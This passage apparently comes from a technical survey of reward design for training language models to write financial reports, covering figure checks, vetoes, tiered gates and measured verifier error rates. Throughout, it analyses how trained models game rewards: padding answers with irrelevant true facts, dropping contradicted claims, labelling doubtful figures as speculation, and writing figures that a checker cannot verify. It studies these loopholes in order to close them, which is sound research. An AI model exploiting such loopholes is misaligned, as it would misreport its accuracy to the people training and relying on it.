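The most direct remedy is to list the required figures for each prompt before training. The program then divides the number of correct figures by the length of the list, so a missing figure counts as a failure. If the list for the example contains the 20 figures in the company's annual report, D's score changes sharply.

| Report | Share of stated figures right | Share of required figures right | F1 |
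|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

D's graded sum falls from 0.615 to 0.39, and a veto that requires the whole list gives D zero. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a factual checklist for each question in advance, so this work doesn't have to be done during training.

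If a reward uses a list of required figures and penalizes missing and wrong figures equally, a model that cannot find a figure loses nothing by inventing one. The penalty should therefore be larger for a wrong figure than for a missing one, and the list should contain only figures that the model can obtain from its sources.

A minimum count needs less preparation. Ant Group's reward for financial answers used one, and answers contained fewer facts without it. But a model can meet the minimum with the easiest figures, such as the number of shares or last year's revenue, and leave out a restated segment result. The count should at least exclude repeated figures.

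Rewarding recall against the filing would encourage a model to copy its tables, because a filing contains far more figures than any report should repeat. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in weather reporting by measuring recall against a forecast discussion written by a professional. A judge extracts the claims from both texts. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports, excluding claims it neither supports nor refutes. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the model's report supports. The reward combines their F1 with a rubric score. Training raised the F1 of a small Qwen model by 67% according to the training judge, and by 24% and 60% according to two other judges.

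Excluding neutral claims from precision can also leave specific figures unscored. In one published report, the judge labelled four claims supported, one refuted and four neutral, which gives a precision of 0.8. The neutral claims contained most of the specific measurements, including rainfall totals and wind speeds. A financial check that skips every figure missing from its reference would likewise let a model replace checkable numbers with uncheckable ones.

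A rubric criterion for quantitative support raises *d*. If stating a figure earns a criterion worth 0.05 and *q* is 0.6, stating it raises the expected reward under a veto when *p* exceeds 92%. If the criterion is worth 0.10, the threshold falls to 86%. The judge only has to check whether a conclusion is based on a number, since the program checks whether the number is right.

The designer also has to decide what score a report with no figures receives, because its accuracy is zero divided by zero. If such a report counts as a pass, a model could avoid a veto by leaving out every figure. This choice can also change measured scores considerably. Amatya and colleagues report that FAITH's precision on one set of instructions was 0.101 when answers without claims scored zero, and 0.781 when the calculation left them out.

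### DeepFinance's traceability score

DeepFinance's evidence traceability score addresses omission in more detail than most published rewards for financial reports. The judge checks each claim against the tool data and tags it as hard (stated as fact) or soft (explicitly marked as speculation). The program then converts the judge's verdicts into the values that ModelScope lists.

| Verdict | Meaning | Value |
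|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence directly supports the claim | +1 |
| Contradicted | The evidence conflicts with the claim | −1.4 |
| No evidence | Stated as fact, with no support | −0.9 |
| Unclear | Related evidence, but not enough to decide | −0.4 |
| Acceptable speculation | Openly speculative, not disguised fact | 0 |

The program adds the values, divides by the number of hard claims, and multiplies the result by three factors:

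> base = sum of values ÷ number of hard claims
>
> attribution factor = 1 − 0.7 × misattribution rate
>
> selection factor = the smaller of 1 and (extracted claims ÷ expected claims)
>
> digit factor = 0.65 + 0.35 × share of numbers and dates covered
>
> score = base × attribution factor × selection factor × digit factor

A misattribution rate of 10% multiplies the score by 0.93, and covering only half the numbers and dates multiplies it by 0.825.

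Suppose 20 claims are expected and the report makes 20 hard claims, 19 supported and one contradicted. With no misattribution and full digit coverage, the score is (19 − 1.4) ÷ 20 = 0.88. If the model drops the contradicted claim, the base rises to 19 ÷ 19 = 1, the selection factor falls to 19 ÷ 20, and the score is 0.95. Without the selection factor, it would be 1.00. Dropping the claim therefore still raises the score, but the selection factor reduces the gain from 0.12 to 0.07.

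| What happens to the twentieth claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Stated and supported | 1.00 |
| Left out | 0.95 |
| Stated, evidence unclear | 0.93 |
| Stated, no evidence | 0.905 |
| Stated and contradicted | 0.88 |

The remaining gain is useful because it discourages guessing. As long as a report makes no more hard claims than expected, each supported claim adds 0.05 and each contradicted one subtracts 0.07. Stating a claim raises the expected reward when the model is more than 58% sure of it, the same threshold as in *Honesty over Accuracy* with λ = 1.4. Without the selection factor, adding an uncertain claim to 19 supported ones would never raise the expected reward. Under a veto, the model would need to be far more confident to benefit from stating most figures.

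The formula is weaker in how it treats speculation. Soft claims, those labelled as speculation, don't count in the denominator of the base, but the judge extracts them along with the others. If they count towards the selection factor, a report with 19 supported claims and one soft claim scores 1.00. A model would then score higher by labelling a doubtful figure as speculation than by leaving it out, provided that the judge accepts the label.

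The deterrent also depends on how the system sets the expected number of claims, which ModelScope's documentation does not explain. A number fixed for each question would penalise omission as in the example. If the system estimates the number from the report's length or content, a shorter report has a lower expected number, and leaving out the contradicted claim could raise the score to 1.00.

Dropping one contradicted claim raises the full reward by only 0.014 when traceability has a weight of 0.2. A fall of 0.028 in the analysis score, which has a weight of 0.5, cancels that gain. AgentScope nevertheless warns that too much emphasis on factuality produces cautious, shallow "data couriers". In its own case study, however, the trained model's report on a question about Chinese brands expanding abroad had about 21 citations, up from about ten. This result covers only one question, and the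 reward in that run put most weight on analysis.

### When a model adds figures to pass

Rewards for detail can instead teach a model to add accurate but irrelevant facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. Similarly, a model could fill a report on a small retailer with accurate figures about the retail sector.

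Their reward for Llama 3.1 8B has three parts:

> precision = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1)
>
> detail = log(1 + supported claims)
>
> relevance = 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0

The extra 1 in the first denominator already discourages very short answers. A single correct claim scores 0.50, while 20 correct claims score 0.95. In the example, this formula gives D 0.83 and B 0.90, so B scores higher on the check without any list of required figures.

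The researchers trained the model with different combinations and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The number in brackets is the weight on detail, and relevance has a weight of 0.1 where included.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
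| Precision and detail (0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both measures of factuality but made the answers less useful, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term restored the win rate, and a heavier weight on detail lowered it again. Amatya and colleagues found the same weakness when they retrained a model with this reward for a tenth of the published number of steps. About 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims.

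Coverage rubrics cause similar padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counters it by adding a second term that credits part of an answer only if it is both necessary and correct. On a set of medical questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0%, with similar coverage and shorter answers. A figure check can apply the same test by giving coverage credit only for figures on the required list, while still penalising errors in any other figures the report states.

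## What happens when the figure check is wrong?

A figure check can reject a correct figure (a false alarm) or pass a wrong one (a false accept). The damage to training depends on how often the check errs, how much each verdict affects the reward, and whether the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### One figure, from text to verdict

Suppose a report states that Apple's total operating expenses were $62.2 billion in fiscal 2025. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses this item to illustrate its verifier, which compares numerical answers with filed data. Checking the report would take five steps.

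1. Extraction: the program finds the figure in the text and converts "$62.2 billion" to $62,200 million.
2. Binding: the program works out what the figure refers to, which means the company (Apple), the measure (total operating expenses), the period (fiscal 2025) and the unit (dollars).
3. Lookup or recalculation: the program looks for a filed value that matches on all four. If there is none, it calculates one. Apple spent $34,550 million on research and development and $27,601 million on selling, general and administrative costs, which makes $62,151 million.
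4. Tolerance: the program compares the two values and allows for rounding. Here they differ by $49 million.
5. Verdict: the figure passes or fails, or the program abstains because it could not complete an earlier step.

Whether the figure passes in this case depends on the tolerance. VeriFin allows an error of up to half a unit in the last digit reported in the filing, or $0.5 million, so it would reject the figure. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) allows up to half a unit in the last digit of the claim, or $50 million, so its scorer would accept it. Reports routinely round to the nearest $0.1 billion, and a tolerance meant for exact answers would wrongly reject nearly every figure rounded this way.

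Binding can go wrong in more ways. In each of the invented cases below, a single fault makes the check reject the right figure and accept a particular wrong one.

| Fault in the check | Right figure it rejects | Wrong figure it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a table in thousands as millions | Revenue of $4.13 billion | Revenue of $4.13 trillion |
| Looks up the calendar year instead of the fiscal year | Sales for the year to September | Sales for the year to December, labelled as fiscal |
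| Uses the original filing after a restatement | The restated profit | The withdrawn profit |
| Treats an adjusted measure as the standard one | Adjusted earnings, correctly labelled | Standard earnings, labelled as adjusted |

Real checks make similar mistakes. VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with data for fiscal 2026. In another case, it treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value and wrongly adjusted for depreciation. Units can also change without any sign in the table. Values in Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings, were in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023 and have been in dollars since.

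### Error rates of financial verifiers

Four studies measured how often financial verifiers err. None used its verifier as a reward for writing reports, so the error rates are for verifiers that no model had yet been trained against.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to 600 questions about subtotals in the annual filings of 28 US companies. In VeriFin, a language model proposes which measure, period and formula a question calls for, and rules check the proposal against the filing's XBRL data. Z3, a program that decides whether equations and inequalities can hold at the same time, then tests the answer.

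| Model that answered | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 6% | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 9% | 0 | 92 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 436 | 49 | 10% | 0 | 107 |
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 17% | 0 | 231 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 50 | 40% | 0 | 460 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 73 | 68% | 0 | 482 |

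VeriFin accepted none of almost 1,400 wrong answers. A language-model judge assessing the same Qwen3-30B answers accepted 87 wrong ones and 166 right ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right ones. The benchmark suits VeriFin, though, because its questions come from calculations that companies declare in their filings, which VeriFin also relies on. On two other sets of financial questions, VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers, but it abstained on 18% to 51% of one set and 20% to 38% of the other.

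False alarms matter more for a gate. Their rate varied more than tenfold depending on which model wrote the answers, so a rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another model, or for the same model after training.

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) added checks on publication dates, comparability and financial definitions to the same approach. They compared their verifier with a judge on five benchmarks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model for both.

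| Benchmark (answers) | Wrong accepted, FinVerify | Wrong accepted, judge | Right rejected, FinVerify | Right rejected, judge | Abstained, FinVerify | Abstained, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning (357) | 21 | 120 | 65 | 12 | 67 | 1 |
| FinQA (600) | 49 | 26 | 46 | 333 | 83 | 24 |
| TAT-QA (600) | 43 | 15 | 13 | 338 | 39 | 5 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 4 | 10 | 6 | 22 | 17 | 0 |
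| XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 4 | 17 | 247 | 4 | 3 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, the VeriFin benchmark, where it could read the filed data. On FinQA and TAT-QA, where it had only a passage and a table, it accepted more wrong answers than the judge did. It rejected 65 of the 167 right answers in Agent Finance Reasoning, whose long answers most resemble reports. The comparison favours FinVerify, because the judge could not see the full filings or the underlying tables. Guan and colleagues derived their error categories from the wrong answers in Agent Finance Reasoning, so its result on that benchmark is not an independent test.

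The two verifiers can be compared on XBRLFiling because both papers used the same answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 501 right answers, VeriFin rejected 46 (9.2%) and FinVerify 17 (3.4%). FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and VeriFin none.

Guan and colleagues also had a language model classify 190 wrong answers by their earliest cause. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76%, a wrong definition or method for 17%, and arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity errors for only 1%. A check that only repeats the report's sums would therefore catch very few of these errors. One answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, and the four items it added did sum to that total. But the filing's formula also included inventory of $4,804 million, which brought the total to $13,750 million.

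### Right numbers in the wrong place

A simple check might test only whether a number occurs somewhere in the filing. NumTrace, a benchmark of 540 questions about 2,163 SEC documents, measures the errors that such a check would miss. It gives each number in an agent's answer separate verdicts for value and binding. The value verdict is whether the agent copied or calculated the number correctly from its source, and the binding verdict is whether the number refers to what the agent claims.

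One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but the group held 2,854,645 shares in total. The number 256 appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group.

Across three agents, 95% to 99% of the scored numbers passed on value, but 5% to 15% passed on value and failed on binding. On ordinary financial statements, 0.7% to 5.4% passed on value and failed on binding. In one of those cases, an agent gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million, which is only the long-term debt falling due. The full amount is $4,955 million.

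If Baidu's verifier for report commentary matches numbers without their labels, it can accept a number from the source data that is attached to the wrong label. Comparing each figure with the value its sentence calls for would reject 337 of the 374 binding errors in NumTrace that have a numerical right answer. The other 37 would pass because the figure happens to equal the right value, often when an agent cited the wrong year but the number had not changed.

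In an early sample, 172 of the 224 failures reported by the NumTrace scorer were its own mistakes. Repairing the scorer raised Claude Opus 5.5's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 claims scored by the repaired version. When the results were weighted to represent all the claims, 19.8% of those that failed on binding were correct and 4.9% of those that passed were wrong.

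Those percentages are shares of the scorer's verdicts, but a reward designer needs to know how often the scorer rejects right figures and accepts wrong ones. Combined with its 90.6% pass rate, the percentages imply that it rejected about 2% of the right claims and accepted about 37% of the wrong ones. Many of the false accepts concerned group holdings, so the false-accept rate may be lower for income statements.

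The analyst found that 26 of the 31 figures in the sample that failed on value were correct. Almost every number in the sample was correct, so even rare false alarms outnumbered the real errors. As training makes a model more accurate, false alarms from a figure check will outnumber real errors for the same reason.

### Two checks that have to agree

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, trained small models to translate loan covenants (financial conditions a borrower must meet) into formulas that Z3 can apply. They then used the formulas to check seven other models' answers to 2,527 compliance questions. The formulas caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the wrong answers and flagged 4.3% to 5.7% of the right ones. These flags include every question that a formula could not answer, so some are abstentions rather than false alarms.

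False flags fell to at most 0.8% when Hall and Eiers used only formulas that two separately trained models agreed on, and those formulas still caught at least 94.4% of errors. The Z3 solver proved agreement for 92% of the clauses, and an analyst would review the rest. A figure check could likewise reject a figure only when two independent extractions both show that it is wrong.

Agreement doesn't remove shared mistakes. Of the 397 formulas that answered every benchmark question correctly, 50 differed from the reference formula in some situation, and 47 of those applied a covenant before it took effect, a situation the benchmark didn't include. A systematic fault in a figure check can go unnoticed in the same way if the test reports include no restated year or unusual fiscal calendar.

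### How each design passes false alarms on

The more figures a report has, the more likely it is to have at least one false alarm, just as with real errors. The table shows the average reward that report A, with 20 correct figures and a rubric score of 0.60, would lose under each rule if false alarms occur independently. The weight on figures and the cap are both 0.3, as before.

| False-alarm rate per figure | Chance that A fails | Loss, veto | Loss, pass/fail sum or cap | Loss, product | Loss, graded sum |
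|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

At FinVerify's 3.4% false-alarm rate on XBRLFiling, a veto would reject about half of all fully correct reports. At VeriFin's 9.2%, it would reject about 85%. It might reject fewer real reports, because many of their figures only need to be looked up, whereas every XBRLFiling question requires a calculation. False alarms also cluster in the same reports, so more reports have none.

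False alarms also strengthen a veto's bias towards short reports. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, A passes 36% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.22, while D, with only five figures, passes 77% of the time and earns 0.35. D has the higher average reward whenever the false-alarm rate exceeds 1.9%. Under the graded sum, both lose the same amount on average, so A stays 0.105 ahead whatever the false-alarm rate.

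A fault that hits every report in a group equally has a different effect. If the check misreads revenue for one company and all the reports state it correctly, a veto gives every report a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The graded sum lowers each reward by 0.015, but this cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average, so the other differences between the reports still affect training.

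### How each design passes false accepts on

If the check misses report B's one wrong figure, B's reward under a veto rises from 0 to 0.80, the highest in the group. Under the graded sum, it rises only from 0.845 to 0.86. A veto therefore prevents a high rubric score from making up for a wrong figure only when the check catches the error.

Random false accepts rarely let a report with many errors through. Report C has eight wrong figures, and a veto would pass it only if the check missed all of them. Even if the check independently missed each one 37% of the time, that would happen in about one in 2,800 such reports. But if all eight figures come from last year's column and the check reads the same column, it would accept them all.

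The most harmful faults make the check fail correct reports and pass wrong ones. Suppose the check looks up last year's revenue by mistake. In a group of four reports, three correctly state this year's revenue and the fourth gives last year's. All other figures are right. Under a veto, only the fourth report receives any reward, so its advantage is +1.73, while each of the others gets −0.58.

When rubric scores are equal, the graded sum gives the same advantages as the veto, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the gap of 0.015. But if the fourth report's rubric score is 0.05 lower, perhaps because its account of growth doesn't fit its revenue, the graded sum ranks it last while the veto still ranks it first. With a sum, rubric scores can therefore outweigh a faulty check on a given prompt. Over many prompts, though, unrelated differences in analysis average out, and the small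 bias from the faulty check remains.

### What training does with unreliable verdicts

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, most of them in mathematics and coding. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. For random errors, one number summarises how much of the signal survives:

> *J* = 1 − false-accept rate − false-alarm rate

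On average, the reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks to *J* times its true size. Theory predicts that learning slows when *J* is above zero, stops at zero and collapses below it. With the error rates estimated from NumTrace, *J* is about 0.61 for a single figure, so a graded sum keeps about 61% of the figure's effect on the reward. A veto has to separate a fully correct report of 20 figures from one with a single error, and false alarms on the other 19 figures reduce *J* for that comparison to about 0.41.

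Some models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, and in a coding study, flipping the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The coding study is closer to random false alarms on reports, because these affect some reports in a group and not others.

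In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied patterned errors. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a perfect checker to which they had added faults, and measured true accuracy with the original checker. When the faulty checker rejected right answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format. Training took longer but ended at a similar accuracy.

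False accepts did more lasting harm. One faulty checker accepted answers within a fixed percentage of the right value, much as a loose figure check would. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything the models wrote, and true accuracy stopped improving well below the normal level. Halving the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the right value made the results worse, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. A figure check that tolerated overstated profits but not understated ones would create similar pressure.

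Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus. A fault that caused complete collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the false accepts and combined it with correct reasoning.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models as the judge, and had three stronger models score the results. Two inexpensive choices of judge came within 1 to 3 points, on average, of the best judge tested. In finance, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge achieved about 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost about 99% less than with the strong models.

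This result has limited bearing on a veto based on a figure check. The study's reward is a weighted sum over many criteria, so one wrong verdict changes it only slightly, as in an additive design. A judge's mistakes also vary with the criterion and the wording of the answer, while an extraction program that picks the wrong fiscal year does so for every report on that company. Plesner and colleagues didn't run a dedicated test for biases that a model could exploit.

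Their weaker results also support the view that the type of error matters. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both agreed with the reference judges at an F1 score of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best models, but when Qwen3-8B judged its own training, it ended up worse than it was before training.

In a small comparison in FormaFin's training stage, Hall and Eiers rewarded a model for writing correct covenant formulas, using either solver tests or a judge's verdict. The model reached 94.8% accuracy with the solver tests and 91.4% with the judge, apparently because the judge overlooked small errors such as a wrong threshold. An all-or-nothing version of the solver reward led to 95.0%, so a strict rule did no harm when the tests were reliable.

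### When the check is unsure

The simplest way to handle doubts about the figure check is to get a second opinion. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a method for mathematics that uses a small language model to review only the answers a rule-based checker rejects. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. If the figure check acts as a veto, a second model would reduce false alarms, but any wrong figure it accepted would become a false accept. Each figure it accepted would need support from a specific value in the filing, not just a plausible explanation.

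The check will leave some figures undecided. FinVerify rejects an answer only when a fixed rule proves a violation, and it abstains when evidence is missing or when only a learned model flags a problem. The report still needs a score. Counting an abstention as a failure would make a veto unusable. If the check abstained on 20% of figures, only about 1% of fully correct 20-figure reports would pass. Counting it as a pass would give full credit to unconfirmed figures.

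A compromise is to let only proven mismatches trigger the veto and pass the undecided figures to a weighted part:

> reward = 0 if any figure is proved wrong, otherwise *w* × (share of figures confirmed) + (1 − *w*) × *q*

With *w* = 0.3, report A earns 0.72 if the check confirms all 20 figures and 0.66 if it confirms 16 and abstains on four. The designer can also restrict the veto to serious errors, so that fewer verdicts can void a report.

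This rule gives a model an incentive to make doubtful figures impossible to check, because an unconfirmed figure lowers the reward by 0.015 while a figure proved wrong removes the whole reward. The model could omit the period or call a number "adjusted" without defining the adjustment. The check should therefore abstain only when the trusted data lack the value, and treat a figure as wrong when the report leaves its company, period or unit unclear.

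The NumTrace results suggest that writing style can greatly affect how many figures a check covers. The scorer could not assess 4% of the numbers written by GPT-6 Astra and 37% of those written by Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because the cited sources contained no fact it could use. Neither model had been trained against the scorer. Training that rewarded unconfirmed figures more than wrong ones could push a model towards writing more figures that the scorer can't assess.

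## Can important figures gate the reward while minor ones only count towards it?

Under a strict veto, a wrong footnote figure costs as much as wrong revenue, and any one of 20 verdicts can void a report. In a tiered gate, only the headline figures can do that. The minor figures earn weighted credit, as they would in an additive reward:

> reward = *h* × (*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *q*)

Here *h* is 1 if every headline figure is right and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the share of minor figures that are right.

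### Headline figures as the gate

Suppose the four-report example has three headline figures (revenue, net income and earnings per share) and 17 minor ones, with *w* = 0.3. Report B's single error could be in revenue or in a footnote figure, such as next year's lease payments. The table assumes that C has the wrong net income and D states all three headline figures. Advantages are in brackets.

| Report | B's error is in revenue | B's error is in a footnote figure |
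|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 (+1.15) | 0.72 (+0.54) |
| B | 0 (−0.99) | 0.84 (+0.92) |
| C | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−1.68) |
| D | 0.615 (+0.84) | 0.615 (+0.22) |

B ranks either joint last or first, depending on which figure is wrong. A strict veto would give it zero in both cases, and a graded sum would give it 0.845 in both.

The shorter list also preserves most of the learning signal. If each figure is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, all eight reports in a group fail a 20-figure gate 91% of the time, but a three-figure gate only 0.3% of the time. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct figures, the three-figure gate rejects 6% of fully correct reports, compared with 33% for the 20-figure gate.

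Under this rule, good analysis can still make up for minor errors, though not for a wrong headline figure. Each minor error lowers the reward by 0.018, and a rise of 0.025 in the rubric score offsets that. If C's eight errors were all in minor figures, C would earn 0.719, almost the same as A. The gate therefore needs a second condition that limits how many minor figures can be wrong.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) uses a two-part rule of this kind in a benchmark of questions about annual reports. It tested 20 models on 2,967 questions covering 495 reports. When a question asks for a company's key financial metrics, the judge accepts an answer only if it contains all the headline metrics (revenue, net income and, where applicable, earnings per share) and at least 60% of the metrics in the reference answer. If the reference lists ten metrics,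 three of them headline ones, an answer needs those three and at least three others, so an answer with nine metrics still fails if the missing one is net income.

This rule grades benchmark answers. As a training reward, it would be all-or-nothing. The 60% mark applies to the share of expected metrics an answer contains. It would be a lenient pass mark for figure accuracy, since C has exactly 60% of its figures right.

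A closer match in training comes from Huawei, for models that answer questions about images. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, call their method RLR³. Each prompt has a rubric of about three criteria, which are either essential or additional and have weights from 1 to 3. A program checks the criteria that have an exact answer, and a judge scores the rest. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it becomes zero in two cases:

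- the response fails one essential criterion, with a score below 0.5;
- the response only partly meets two essential criteria, with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1.

One partly met essential criterion therefore lowers the reward without reducing it to zero, and additional criteria can make up that loss. In a financial report, "partly met" could mean giving the right revenue without the period it covers. A report would keep most of its credit after one such lapse but get nothing after two.

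Whether a response passes this gate also depends on the other responses in its group. Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores to widen the gaps between responses. Suppose three responses score 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96 on an essential criterion, all above the method's threshold. Stretching changes the scores to 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50, so the last two responses now count as partly meeting the criterion. If this also happens on another essential criterion, both get zero reward, though they might have kept their rewards in a weaker group. Marking each headline figure either right or wrong avoids this, because stretching leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged.

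RLR³ beat a reward based on checkable final answers on all three training sets, with average scores over 15 benchmarks of 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. Yu and colleagues did not test the gate separately, so the gain may come from the richer rubrics or the stretched scores. Each prompt also had only about three criteria, so the results are weak evidence of how a gate would work on a long list of figures.

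In RLR³, the extracting model is not given the correct answer, so it cannot copy it. When the model was given the answers, the rate of undeserved credit on responses designed to fool the system rose from 18.0% to 22.4%. A language model that extracts figures for a financial figure check should likewise not be given the filed value.

### Deciding which errors are serious

A tiered gate needs a list of headline figures, but Spörer notes that "key" metric has no universally accepted definition. Many annual reports have a summary page with measures specific to the company, such as organic growth or, for a bank, net interest margin. Human annotators who skipped that page and went straight to the financial statements typically missed the metrics the company considered most important, and a fixed list of three headline figures would miss them too.

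Accountants address a similar problem with the concept of materiality. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the agency's staff treat an error in a company's financial statements as material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report.

In one of the bulletin's examples, a company's errors overstate net income and earnings per share by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff reject this reasoning because relying on a percentage threshold alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law", though they accept one as a first step. The bulletin also lists circumstances that can make a small error material, and a program can check for some of them if it has the right data.

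| The error... | What a program could do |
|---|---|
| hides a change in earnings or another trend | Compare the direction of change using the stated and filed figures |
| turns a loss into income, or the reverse | Compare the signs |
| hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Compare both figures with the consensus forecast |
| concerns a segment important to the business | Look the segment up in a list prepared for that company |
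| affects compliance with loan covenants | Apply the covenant's formula to both figures |
| increases managers' pay | Apply the bonus terms, if they are available as data |
| conceals an unlawful transaction | Very little, because the evidence lies outside the figures |

Suppose a company's revenue rose from $4.05 billion to $4.13 billion, but a report gives the new figure as $4.00 billion. The error is about 3%, which is within a 5% tolerance, but it turns a 2% rise into a 1% fall and makes any explanation of that fall wrong too. A program can detect this by replacing the stated figure with the filed one and checking whether the direction of change, the sign or the comparison with forecasts changes. If any of them does, the error triggers the gate, even if the figure is not on the headline list.

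A percentage threshold can also be exploited. The bulletin warns about managers who misstate earnings by just less than the threshold, and a trained model can drift towards such errors without intent, as happened in the earlier arithmetic experiments with a loose tolerance.

Two of the bulletin's rules on multiple errors also apply to rewards. Companies should assess each error separately, because an overstatement of revenue remains material even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged. They should then assess the errors together, since several small ones can make the statements misleading as a whole. For a reward, this means checking revenue and expenses individually, not just profit, and limiting the number of minor errors.

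Companies sometimes argue the reverse, that a large error is immaterial because of its circumstances. Thomson Reuters' *Top SEC accountant continues focus on materiality assessment of financial reporting errors* quotes Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, as saying that this argument gets harder to make as the error grows. A tiered gate could therefore also void a report for a very large error in a minor figure, such as lease payments given in billions instead of millions.

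The analogy has limits. The bulletin covers a company's own accounts, which contain estimates as well as exact amounts, and it treats the imprecision of an estimate as relevant. A model that copies a figure from a filing has access to the exact value, so there is less reason to tolerate an error beyond rounding. A program also cannot judge what a reasonable investor would consider important in "surrounding circumstances" that nobody has turned into data, so people have to decide this when they write the list and the rules for each type of company.

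### Caps, products and thresholds

Another way to soften a gate is to reduce the penalty for failing it. The table shows the reward for a report with a rubric score of 0.80 as its figures improve. The threshold and the cap both use a pass mark of 95%.

| Figures right out of 20 | Threshold (zero below the mark) | Cap at 0.3 below the mark | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
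| 19 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The threshold gives the entire reward for one correction, from 18 to 19 correct figures, and nothing for the others. Better analysis can't make up for errors below the threshold, and a single remaining error doesn't reduce the reward. The cap has a smaller jump, from 0.30 to 0.80, and below the threshold it still distinguishes between reports with rubric scores under 0.3. The product adds 0.04 for every correction, so it keeps the most partial credit, but a better analysis can easily offset a single error.

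*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the study of rewards for brevity mentioned earlier, compared a product with thresholds in training. Its method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the score for an answer's quality by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer relative to the group's average:

> reward = quality × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length)

The alternative subtracts a length penalty only if the quality score is above a threshold. The two rules are identical when quality is either 1 or 0, but they differ in the chat experiments, where a reward model scores quality on a continuous scale.

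With the product, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat quality, rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average answer stayed at almost 1,180 tokens. Training without length control raised the score to 90.6 and doubled the average length. The thresholded versions got less task reward than training without length control at every threshold tried, and their answers became shorter than the untrained model's. The researchers attribute this to the sudden change at the threshold.

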